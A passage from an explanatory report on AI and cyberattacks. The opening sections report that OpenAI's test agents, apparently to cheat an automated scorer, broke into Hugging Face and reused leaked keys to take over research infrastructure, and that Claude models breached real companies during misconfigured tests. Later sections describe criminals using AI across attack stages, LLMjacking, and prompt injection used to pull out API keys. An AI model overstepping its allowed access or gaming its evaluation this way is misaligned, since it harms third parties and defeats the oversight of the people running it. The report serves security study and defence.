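The agents didn't hand it in, because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the assigned flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into anything.

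The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents on the board. OpenAI believes training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. In some training tasks, agents had received rewards after tampering with the systems around them, and the tampering became more common as training went on.

This account of the motive is less certain than the sequence of events. The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model was one of the two that took part in the attack, and they found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.

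### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. It announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a different attack, on OpenAI itself. Agents running another unreleased model had found keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain control of Artifactory. From there they took over part of the company's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool. OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs that day.

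The link between the break-in and OpenAI emerged on July 20. OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in responding to the break-in, and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on July 21.

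OpenAI therefore took 22 days from the first alert about ExploitGym to begin shutting the test down. It has since extended its automated monitoring of what models write as they reason, and it says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But a tool had raised an alert on June 27, and people decided to let the run continue, so better detection alone might not have prevented the attack.

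Hugging Face also had a weakness in its alerts. The agents moved through its clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed the alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what the intruders had done from the full log of their actions. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

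Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June, according to Fortune (2026). It used the model to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own servers kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Many news reports said that American models had refused to help Hugging Face, and the company's own account supports this. Its first disclosure did not name the models, but its later investigation named Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused much of the work, though not all of it. Wijk and colleagues ran into the same problem with OpenAI's filters, which interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

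Some commentators took the episode as an argument against restricting models. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks as saying there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Hugging Face explicitly rejected that conclusion. It advised companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack happens. After the break-in, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme, which addresses the problem only for that company.

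### Other break-ins by models under test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had got into a real organisation's systems. The models responsible were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype.

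These cases needed much less skill. The tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional networks, but someone had misconfigured them, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out. In one case, Claude got into a company's application using methods Anthropic called basic. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), one model identified its target as real partway through and stopped on its own. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on July 23 and notified the affected organisations four days later.

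OpenAI also found that its agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face attack, and had entered a few more accounts during unrelated tests. It found that in May, agents in a separate research project had found six leaked Hugging Face credentials and used them to set up a relay to the internet on the company's site.

### What a thief could do with the same model

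Nobody stole or misused a model in any of these cases. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that even Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The break-in is still useful evidence about misuse, because the agents worked with few refusals and no filters, and a thief with a model's weights could create much the same conditions.

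The agents also broke into a live company that had its own security team, without human direction and without starting from the company's source code. Most tests cannot measure this ability. A thief with the research model could reasonably expect it to do the same against similar targets, and would not have to leave the choice between simulated and destructive commands to the agents.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model. One of its agents repeated the exploit on another Hugging Face server, but the company's systems blocked its attempts to get further into the cluster. The agent had also learned from a message board where the research model did most of the work.

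A thief using someone else's account would also have had to get past the filters. OpenAI says that its filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they had the instructions and software that its customers normally get. This suggests that accidental attacks are less likely in normal use, but it is little evidence about theft, because a thief would be asking the model to attack.

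The attack also used far more computing power than most thieves have. Many of the agents' records ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and just analysing about 1,300 of them took roughly $400,000 worth of AI use. Someone with a few stolen access keys could not run an operation of that size for long before the owners noticed the bills, and someone with stolen model weights would need many processors.

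A thief might not need so many agents, however. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board related to the attack. Before the attack began, most activity there involved schemes to cheat on the test, such as forging records of the agents' own work and replacing the programs they were supposed to attack. A person who wanted only Hugging Face's data could have directed a smaller group to take it from the start.

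It is hard to tell how small that group could be. Agents built on each other's discoveries, and some ruined their own chances at the test to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues think that an agent of similar ability working alone, even for a long time, could not have reached some of the group's milestones, but they could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

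The leaked credentials are another reason for caution. The agents might not have been able to upload their dataset without the 14 credentials that somebody had left in public, since OpenAI saw no sign that they ever opened accounts of their own. A human attacker could probably have registered one easily. The credentials inside Hugging Face mattered more. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents relied mainly on these once they could run code, and that the remedy is the same as against human intruders, which is to give each credential as few permissions as possible and have it expire quickly.

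Akamai, which sells security services, also points out in *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* that every technique in the attack was old. That is true, but the agents also found previously unknown flaws to use them on. OpenAI describes Hugging Face's systems as hardened, which makes OpenAI's models look more capable. Hugging Face was probably better defended than many companies, since it detected the attack and worked out what had happened within days, but one stolen credential there could give an attacker access to far too much.

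## What AI adds to attacks run by people

In most known attacks that involve AI, a person chooses the victim and has a model do part of the work, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody asked OpenAI's agents to carry out. How much of the harm to blame on the AI depends on the uplift, which is the difference between what the person did with the AI and what they would have done without it.

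Suppose a gang uses AI to break into ten companies in a month, and would have broken into eight without it. The uplift from AI is two extra breaches, even if AI did most of the work in all ten. Anthropic thinks of uplift as extra harm and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. The gang gains speed if it gets from a stolen password to control of a network in three hours instead of three days. It gains scale if the same people can attack fifty companies at once instead of five. It gains depth if its members get further into each company, or do something they couldn't do before, such as writing an exploit.

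AI mostly adds speed and scale for a skilled team that could already carry out every step of an attack. It may also let a beginner complete an attack that would otherwise have failed.

### Where AI helps in an intrusion

Security researchers divide an intrusion into a sequence of stages called the kill chain. Attackers study a target, break in, set up a way to return, move to other machines, take data and profit from it. The table combines cases from Anthropic's 2026 report and its earlier *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

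| Stage | What attackers used AI for | What people still did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studying targets | Mapping networks, listing people to deceive | Chose the targets |
| Getting in | Writing exploits, running fake sign-in pages, testing stolen passwords | Approved the break-in, in some campaigns |
| Keeping access | Registering the attackers' devices on victims' accounts, rebuilding detected malware | Adjusted the agents' instructions |
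| Moving through the network | Collecting credentials and trying them on other systems | Approved access to the most sensitive systems, in some campaigns |
| Taking data | Searching databases, sorting and copying files | Reviewed what to take |
| Profiting | Building sites to sell or search stolen data | Decided how to make money from it |

In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that AI's most significant effect on hacking would come from finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic argues that the greater risk is that AI helps attackers across the whole kill chain, the sequence of stages in an attack. None of the hacking operations in its 2026 report depended on a technique that defenders had never seen.

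The evidence so far favours Anthropic, but that could change. The attackers in these cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Mythos models, which are much better at writing exploits. Defenders are also less likely to notice a quiet break-in through an unknown flaw than a noisy one with stolen passwords, so the known cases probably underrepresent exploits.

AI seems to help most with large amounts of tedious work, such as trying thousands of stolen passwords or reading through a copied database. In Anthropic's 2025 case, the AI worked most independently when it was collecting data. Negotiating with victims still takes people's time. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, citing Reuters, describes a US company that contacted its attackers to give in to their demands. The attackers replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity. This is only one anecdote,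 but it fits with AI having sped up the break-ins more than the extortion.

### A campaign with little human labour

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and has confirmed a handful of break-ins. The hackers built software that split each attack into small tasks for many copies of Claude, and they misrepresented the work as legitimate.

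Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, it worked through a victim's database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. At these ratios, one operator could in principle supervise a dozen or more attacks at once.

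The 80 to 90 per cent figure is AI's share of the labour, not a measure of uplift. AI clearly saved human time, but the group was well funded and relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, so with more staff it might have broken into the same few organisations without AI.

Some of that time went on checking Claude's results, which it often overstated by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a smaller obstacle now, because some of the attackers in the 2026 report had built checks into their systems. One had every finding retested to confirm that it gave working access before it went into a report, and another told the agents to supply evidence for each suspected flaw.

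### Malware that agents rebuild

When a security company identifies a piece of malware, it can send its customers a pattern that lets their computers recognise and block it. The attackers then have to write new malware, which takes time and money.

A Russian espionage actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 (short for "Generative Threat Group") automated this step. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If one did, they changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for use again. People intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions, although they also directed the AI during intrusions.

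Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the actor's plans and operations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe. The actor copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports that link the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group.

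State hackers rewrote their malware long before they had AI, so AI mainly lets them do it faster. Anthropic says that attackers like this can, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can write and install them. How much the group gained depends on how much time agents save on each rewrite. Rewriting malware also does little against defences that look for suspicious behaviour, such as a login from an unfamiliar device, rather than for known malware.

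### New vulnerabilities

The Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduate members, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, is better evidence of depth. Its AI agents worked around the clock, looking for flaws in the software inside security and network devices, writing exploits and testing them on copies of the product in the group's own lab. One such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

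Those dozen were only "possible", but the group confirmed several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and had working exploits for several families of devices. Anthropic reports that the group tried these exploits on government organisations' devices, but does not report that any attempt succeeded.

The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. People built the automated processes, read the results and took part in the break-ins. They weren't beginners. One of the students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

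In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the tool's second login check, such as a code sent to a phone.

Google based its conclusion on the script's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also points out that the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a kind of error that language models are good at spotting, but human researchers find such errors too.

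Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and says this may have prevented the attack. The exploit has no known victims. The evidence of AI's role is weaker than in the WordPress case, where Anthropic had a record of the attacker's work with Claude.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a faster and simpler operation. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot and prepared written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned for credentials and stole thousands in under six hours. They fixed their own technical problems and switched between internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

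A person still had to choose the first victim and write or obtain the instructions. Google said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. The number of credentials also doesn't show how many gave access to anything valuable.

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, as saying that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and have benefited. If he is right, investigators who find traces of AI in an attack learn little about how much the AI helped, just as they would learn little from finding that the attacker had used a search engine.

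Attackers no longer need to build such a system themselves, because security testers have published free programs with the agents already set up. The one that worries governments most is ARTEX, which appeared in July 2026. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that it can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, and that attackers used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

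The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes two larger ARTEX campaigns. Microsoft said that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike attributed the other campaign to Vapor Panda, a group based in China.

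These campaigns reached many more organisations than they broke into:

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Known successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected Chinese state group, 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
| GTG-10007 | About 50 | At least three |
| A lone French-speaking political hacker | 42 | At least 14 |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | Nine where it planted malware |

The lone hacker, who ran the AI on stolen keys, had the highest success rate. A political party's website is usually easier to break into than a foreign ministry, so this does not show that the hacker was more skilled than the state groups. Still, one person carried out the kind of campaign that Anthropic thinks would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

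### National figures

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed the spread of attack programs like ARTEX, together with cheap open-weight models and illegal resellers of AI access. The NCSC's statement gave no figure for the rise.

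The NCSC's annual totals don't show the reported rise, which began just after the count for the year to August 2026 ended. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 337 incidents needed the NCSC's support that year, and 80 were nationally significant. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* gives 429 incidents for the previous year, nearly half of them nationally significant. If the NCSC counted the same way in both years, serious incidents fell while criminals and spies were taking up AI, which suggests that the AI-assisted campaigns of early 2026 had not yet produced a wave of serious incidents in Britain.

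The FBI warned on December 5 that hackers had been using AI tools against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement organisations around the world since at least October. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the tools automate every step from the first scan to the theft of data. The FBI named no victims and gave no count. According to The Hacker News, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools, but it did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones.

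Other figures measure how widely the tools have spread. GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed ARTEX on October 8. Researchers searched records of the public internet from June to late November and found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Taking down the original didn't stop people from using copies. But security professionals run these programs too, and finding a control panel doesn't show that it was used in an attack.

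### Did AI cause the rise?

The timing suggests that AI was at least part of the cause. ARTEX came out in July, the FBI traced malicious use of it to August, and the rise the NCSC reported began in September. Several agencies and companies also saw the same tools independently. Software that lets people attack many organisations at once, at little cost, probably had some effect on the number of attacks.

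The published cases can't show how much AI has helped attackers, because companies report only what they catch and choose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable, not typical misuse, and it can see only what people do with Claude. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company. As companies look harder for AI use in attacks, they will find more of it, even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change.

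It is also often hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. The FBI suggests looking for an intruder who quickly alters failed requests and moves on to new credentials, or for the word "artex" in a program's label. But attackers can change the label, and conventional software is also fast. Amazon had working notes from agents caught by its decoys, but it linked the agents to ARTEX with only moderate confidence.

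Suspicions about AI attacks often go beyond the evidence. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, citing the New York Times, reports that US officials increasingly suspect Chinese-affiliated hackers of using ARTEX to break into an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database. US agencies have not confirmed this, and China denies it. Many people blamed AI attacks for technology failures that disrupted American services in November, but Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that officials attributed most of the failures to technical problems. TechRadar suggests that organisations caused some of them by rushing out updates to keep ahead of AI attacks.

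Even when an attacker certainly used AI, much of the attack may have relied on older software. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters collected 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys with a publicly available scanning program. A competent programmer could have built the same system without AI, though perhaps more slowly. ShinyHunters was also carrying out large data thefts before its affiliates used Claude.

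The NCSC's description of the attacks suggests that AI adds only modestly to what attackers can do. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the attackers exploited default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected connections between programs. The NCSC believes organisations could prevent nearly all of this with good basic security, and it finds the tools easy to detect because they are noisy.

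Even attacks that aren't novel can do much more damage when they are cheap. A small company whose data would sell for $500 isn't worth a week of a skilled hacker's time, but it may be worth a few dollars of AI use. A forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes, according to the NCSC. AI probably adds little risk at present for organisations with good basic security, but it could add a lot for the many that have put off fixing known weaknesses, even if it never finds a new flaw.

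### How to measure uplift

A controlled experiment would be the most direct test of how much AI adds. Researchers would randomly assign hackers of different skill levels to work with or without AI. Both groups would have the internet and the usual hacking programs, and would attack identical networks with people defending them. The researchers would compare how long each group took, how many networks it got into and how far it got inside them. None of the case reports contains a comparison like this. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models improve. It would also show only what AI makes possible, not how many criminals take advantage of it.

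Investigators could learn more about real attackers from records they already hold. To know what ARTEX added, Microsoft would have to compare Storm-0940's three hours with the time the group took against similar targets before it had the tool. The comparison would be rough, because the group may also have hired better people or chosen easier victims.

Decoy servers could help track AI's effect on the total number of attacks. If a company kept the same decoys online for several years, it could count both the total attacks on them and those that seem to come from AI agents. If attackers were only replacing their old scripts with agents, the share of AI attacks would rise but the total would stay about the same. If AI were letting people attack more, the total would rise too. These counts wouldn't measure harm, since nobody loses anything when an attacker breaks into a decoy.

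To measure harm, governments would have to count confirmed break-ins separately from attempts, keep the same definitions from year to year, and record how the attackers got in and why investigators think they used AI. The NCSC has already found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing (deceptive messages), misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote-access services. If the number of break-ins grew while the mix of methods stayed the same, AI would probably be helping attackers work faster and at greater scale. A growing share of break-ins through previously unknown flaws, especially by groups that had never used them before, would be a sign that AI was making attacks more sophisticated.

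## Stolen accounts, keys and servers

AI agents that attack companies around the clock need a lot of computing power. Google's threat researchers consider the cost of the best models, and of the computers to run them, one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers can avoid this cost through stolen access, which means using a model through someone else's account, key or server.

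Sysdig, a cloud-security company, coined the name LLMjacking for this in May 2024. Clark (2026) writes in *LLMjacking evolved* that it had become an industrial black market by 2025. Google's Jamie Collier dates the growth later. In *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, an article on the Polish business site Infor.pl, he says that his group saw only a few incidents at the start of 2026 and now sees a whole ecosystem. Google may have encountered the problem later than Sysdig did.

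### Forms of stolen access

Illegal resellers get most of their supply from keys and logins that customers have exposed by accident, according to Anthropic. For example, a programmer might put an API key in a phone app and forget that anyone who downloads the app can read it. Thieves use software to search apps, websites and published code for such keys. Google found a server with a dashboard for sorting and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, some of them keys for AI services.

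Thieves can also hijack a session by using malware to copy a session token from someone's computer, then loading it into another browser. A second login check doesn't prevent this, because the website issues the token after the user has passed the check.

Okta, which sells login security, examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released free on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. It found 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 of them unexpired, and 24 working API keys for AI services. Okta says that most of the computers held AI-related tokens, but it counts Google logins as AI-related, and these open all of Google's services, so the thieves may have collected them without any interest in AI.

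Some companies run open-weight models on their own servers and leave those servers open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running such models, does not ask for a password by default. Clark cites researchers who found about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. According to Techzine, attackers start targeting a server within hours after it appears in internet scan results. The thief can use only the models that the server can run, which are usually weaker than a frontier model. But there is no account for an AI company to cancel, and the owner does not get a bill from one that could reveal the theft.

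An attacker who breaks into a company's cloud account can start new machines there. *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, from the Japanese technology site ITmedia, describes a case investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The attacker got in with an access token that a developer had exposed by mistake, switched on Google's AI service, and asked the cloud provider to raise the victim's limit on graphics processors. The attacker then ran several large machines at the victim's expense, along with an AI system that drew on the victim's data.

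Attackers can also turn an organisation's own AI tool against it. METR, whose researchers examined OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack, had an agent with a control page that outsiders could reach. An attacker found the page, got the agent to reveal its API key and used the key for about three weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

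Anthropic also saw several attackers extract API keys from services that build on other companies' models. They used prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into text that an AI system reads.

### From thief to customer

The people who steal access are often not the people who use it. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a report on cases that Mandiant handled, found that some groups break into companies while others run what it calls LLM Mixers. These services collect stolen access to many accounts and sell subscriptions. A customer sends a request to the mixer, which forwards it through a stolen key and returns the answer. If the owner cancels that key, the mixer can switch to another.

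Brokers often stand between the thieves and the resellers, according to Anthropic. A stolen key has no value to them until someone checks that it works. One group tested keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts, Help Net Security reports. Some sellers promise a free replacement if an account stops working, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story.

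Customers of these services can have their own logins stolen and resold. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold fake Claude access, stole its customers' real logins and sold them to other resellers. Another operation set up fake AI services whose software kept monitoring the victim's computer. When a victim reset a stolen login, the software sent the new one to the thief, so resetting it didn't help until the victim removed the malware.

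Some cheap services rely on fraud rather than stolen keys. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes one called Poison Claude, which collected $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business and had nearly 900 active users. Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China use services like these to reach American models that they can't get directly, so much of the demand may come from people who want help with ordinary work.

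Thieves can also keep the keys and use them for their own attacks, which saves them money and hides who they are.

### Attacks that ran on stolen access

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who attacked companies through a stolen key for about three weeks took it from a company that supplied software to the key's owner. Besides breaking into the French retail chain, they used the key to probe an online identity platform and to continue an attack on a non-profit organisation they had already broken into. One of them also used it to work on a website that sold stolen payment-card records.

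Software suppliers are attractive targets because they hold credentials and data for many customers. Another affiliate broke into one supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacker who got into at least 14 political and media organisations in the spring of 2026, used stolen keys throughout the month-long campaign. The hacker built a program that searched publicly available software packages for keys, tested them and switched between them. The hacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one platform for managing political campaigns, then combined stolen data from several sources into a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with a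 political movement by name.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal motivated by money, targeted AI companies. The criminal had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms. In one of those attacks, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it.

GTG-50020 then obtained an AI vendor's keys for several AI providers by planting instructions in the vendor's automated testing system. The criminal's software immediately switched to those keys and continued attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. A follow-on campaign used similar methods to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but the criminal tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

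Stolen access helped some of these attackers more than others. GTG-50020 and the ShinyHunters affiliates already had AI access and switched to their victims' keys once they had them. The stolen keys saved them money and hid them, but they could already attack companies with AI. Theft may have mattered more to GTG-50029, a hacker who used only stolen keys. The hacker could probably have paid for some access, since a subscription to the best models costs at most about $200 a month, but paying would have left a trail, and the model's maker could have banned the account.

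Attackers also try to use unprotected models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an open AI service. In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their full instructions, which were to find targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The decoy carried out none of this, so the case is evidence only of what the operators intended.

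Between March and May, Zenity, another security company, caught three operators using its decoys as the model behind hacking tools. Sysdig watched a fourth operator in June, but every target was on a private practice network. Clark accepts that the tool may have had a legitimate purpose, although using someone else's server to build it was still theft.

UNC6508, the China-linked group that Google suspects of running open-weight models in its victims' clouds, has attacked North American research organisations since 2023. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the group stayed in some networks for more than a year. Research institutions already use a lot of computing power, so they may not notice an extra model. Because no AI company sees the requests, a spy probably values the privacy more than the money saved on computing.

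### Bills and prices

Sysdig calculated in 2024 that LLMjacking could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day in the worst case. Later that year, it raised the figure to over $100,000 a day for a more expensive model, according to CyberInsider. Some actual bills have since been higher.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that a Google Cloud customer who normally spent $180 a month said they were charged $82,314 in two days, equal to about 38 years of their usual spending.

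| Victim | Cost | Period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud customer | $82,314 | Two days | Customer's own account, in The Hacker News |
| Software architect | $25,000 | One bill | Kirk |
| METR | About $600,000 | About three weeks | METR's estimate, in Biometric Update |
| Company whose keys supplied Jet Night | Nearly $1 million | Under eight hours | Google's findings, in Help Net Security |

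METR's figure is what the credits would have been worth, so METR may not have paid that much. Typical losses are probably smaller than those in these cases, which somebody thought worth reporting. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as saying that individual incidents led to charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

A thief earns far less than the victim loses, because the AI's maker charges the victim full price for every request, while buyers pay the thief much less for access that could stop at any moment. Google found discounts of up to 97 per cent on criminal markets, at which $1,000 worth of AI use sells for $30. Kirk reports discounts of 70 to 90 per cent, which would bring in $100 to $300 for the same amount of use.

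Stolen keys from one of Jet Night's suppliers were used to make more than 500,000 requests, which cost the victim roughly $2 each, or about $1 million in total. To take in $1 million in a month, Jet Night would need nearly 17,000 subscribers paying $60 each. Neither the reseller nor customers with an unlimited plan pay for each request, so only the victim has a reason to limit them. A thief who spent almost nothing to find a key makes a profit by selling it for $50, even if the buyer then runs up a $50,000 bill for the owner.

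The size of a bill is therefore a poor guide to how much crime the key was used for. Thousands of people writing code could run up a bill of $1 million, while an attacker could do serious damage with a few hundred dollars of use.

Collier says criminals will pay little for a private AI account but more for a company's, perhaps because companies have higher limits and more traffic to hide in. The average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled in 2026, although the number of sellers also grew. Demand may have grown faster than supply, or sellers may have had better accounts to offer.

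### What stolen access leaves in place

Someone who steals a key normally gets the same model as the key's owner, with the same refusals and filters. The operators who contacted Symantec's decoy expected this, and spent much of their message trying to talk a commercial model out of refusing.

However, the safeguards did not stop the attackers in Anthropic's cases from using Claude through stolen keys. Theft weakens safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is, because a criminal whose account is banned by the maker can carry on under other names with a supply of stolen keys. Kirk adds that an attack run from a stolen account is much harder for investigators to trace.

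Stolen access bypasses more safeguards when the owner had special permission, as when outsiders used Mythos Preview through a contractor's login, or when the server runs open-weight models. The operator Sysdig watched asked for one model that had already been modified not to refuse requests.

### Defences and where they stop

OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers set a spending cap, which limits how much the owner of a stolen key can lose. But the thief may still be able to use the key to attack someone else for less than the cap allows. An intruder who controls the cloud account can also get around a cap on one key. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a group that tried to create more keys and switch on more services after it got in, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges.

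Companies can also make a key work only from their own internet addresses. This makes a leaked key useless to most thieves, though not to an intruder already inside the company's systems.

Short-lived keys give a thief less time, but they usually depend on a longer-lived credential that is used to get new ones, and malware can steal that too. A newer method ties a session to one device, so a copied token fails elsewhere. Chrome has supported it on Windows since March 2026, but websites must add support too, and few have had time to. Criminals quickly found ways around an earlier Google measure that encrypted browser data.

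Defenders and attackers can use the same tools to scan for leaked keys, and each side tries to find them first. Okta's researchers found the 24 working keys with the same public program that a ShinyHunters affiliate used to search 1.8 million apps. Google says it detects and blocks leaked keys that people try to use with Gemini. Scanning public code can't find a key that a thief took from a private system.

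Unusual use is often the clearest sign of theft. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders turned on AI services that had been off, so an alert for that change could have caught them before the victim's bill grew. A thief who keeps requests small or rotates among many keys is harder to notice. Google's John Hultquist thinks intruders can go unnoticed especially easily now, because companies are still working out how much AI they will use themselves. The owner of a forgotten model server probably isn't monitoring it at all.

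Jet Night's outages suggest that cancelling keys and banning accounts disrupts resellers. But resellers have adapted by offering replacements, and bans do them little harm as long as new keys are easy to find.

Companies can sue the resellers. In early 2025, Microsoft made public a lawsuit against a network that had collected Microsoft customers' exposed credentials, got around safeguards on the company's AI services and sold the access. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network relied on, and Microsoft later named defendants in several countries. A company can take down a known service this way, but it first has to identify the people behind it, and a court order from one country may not be enforceable against them in another. In 2026, Google saw more buyers and more sellers of AI accounts.

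## Refusals, filters and vetted access

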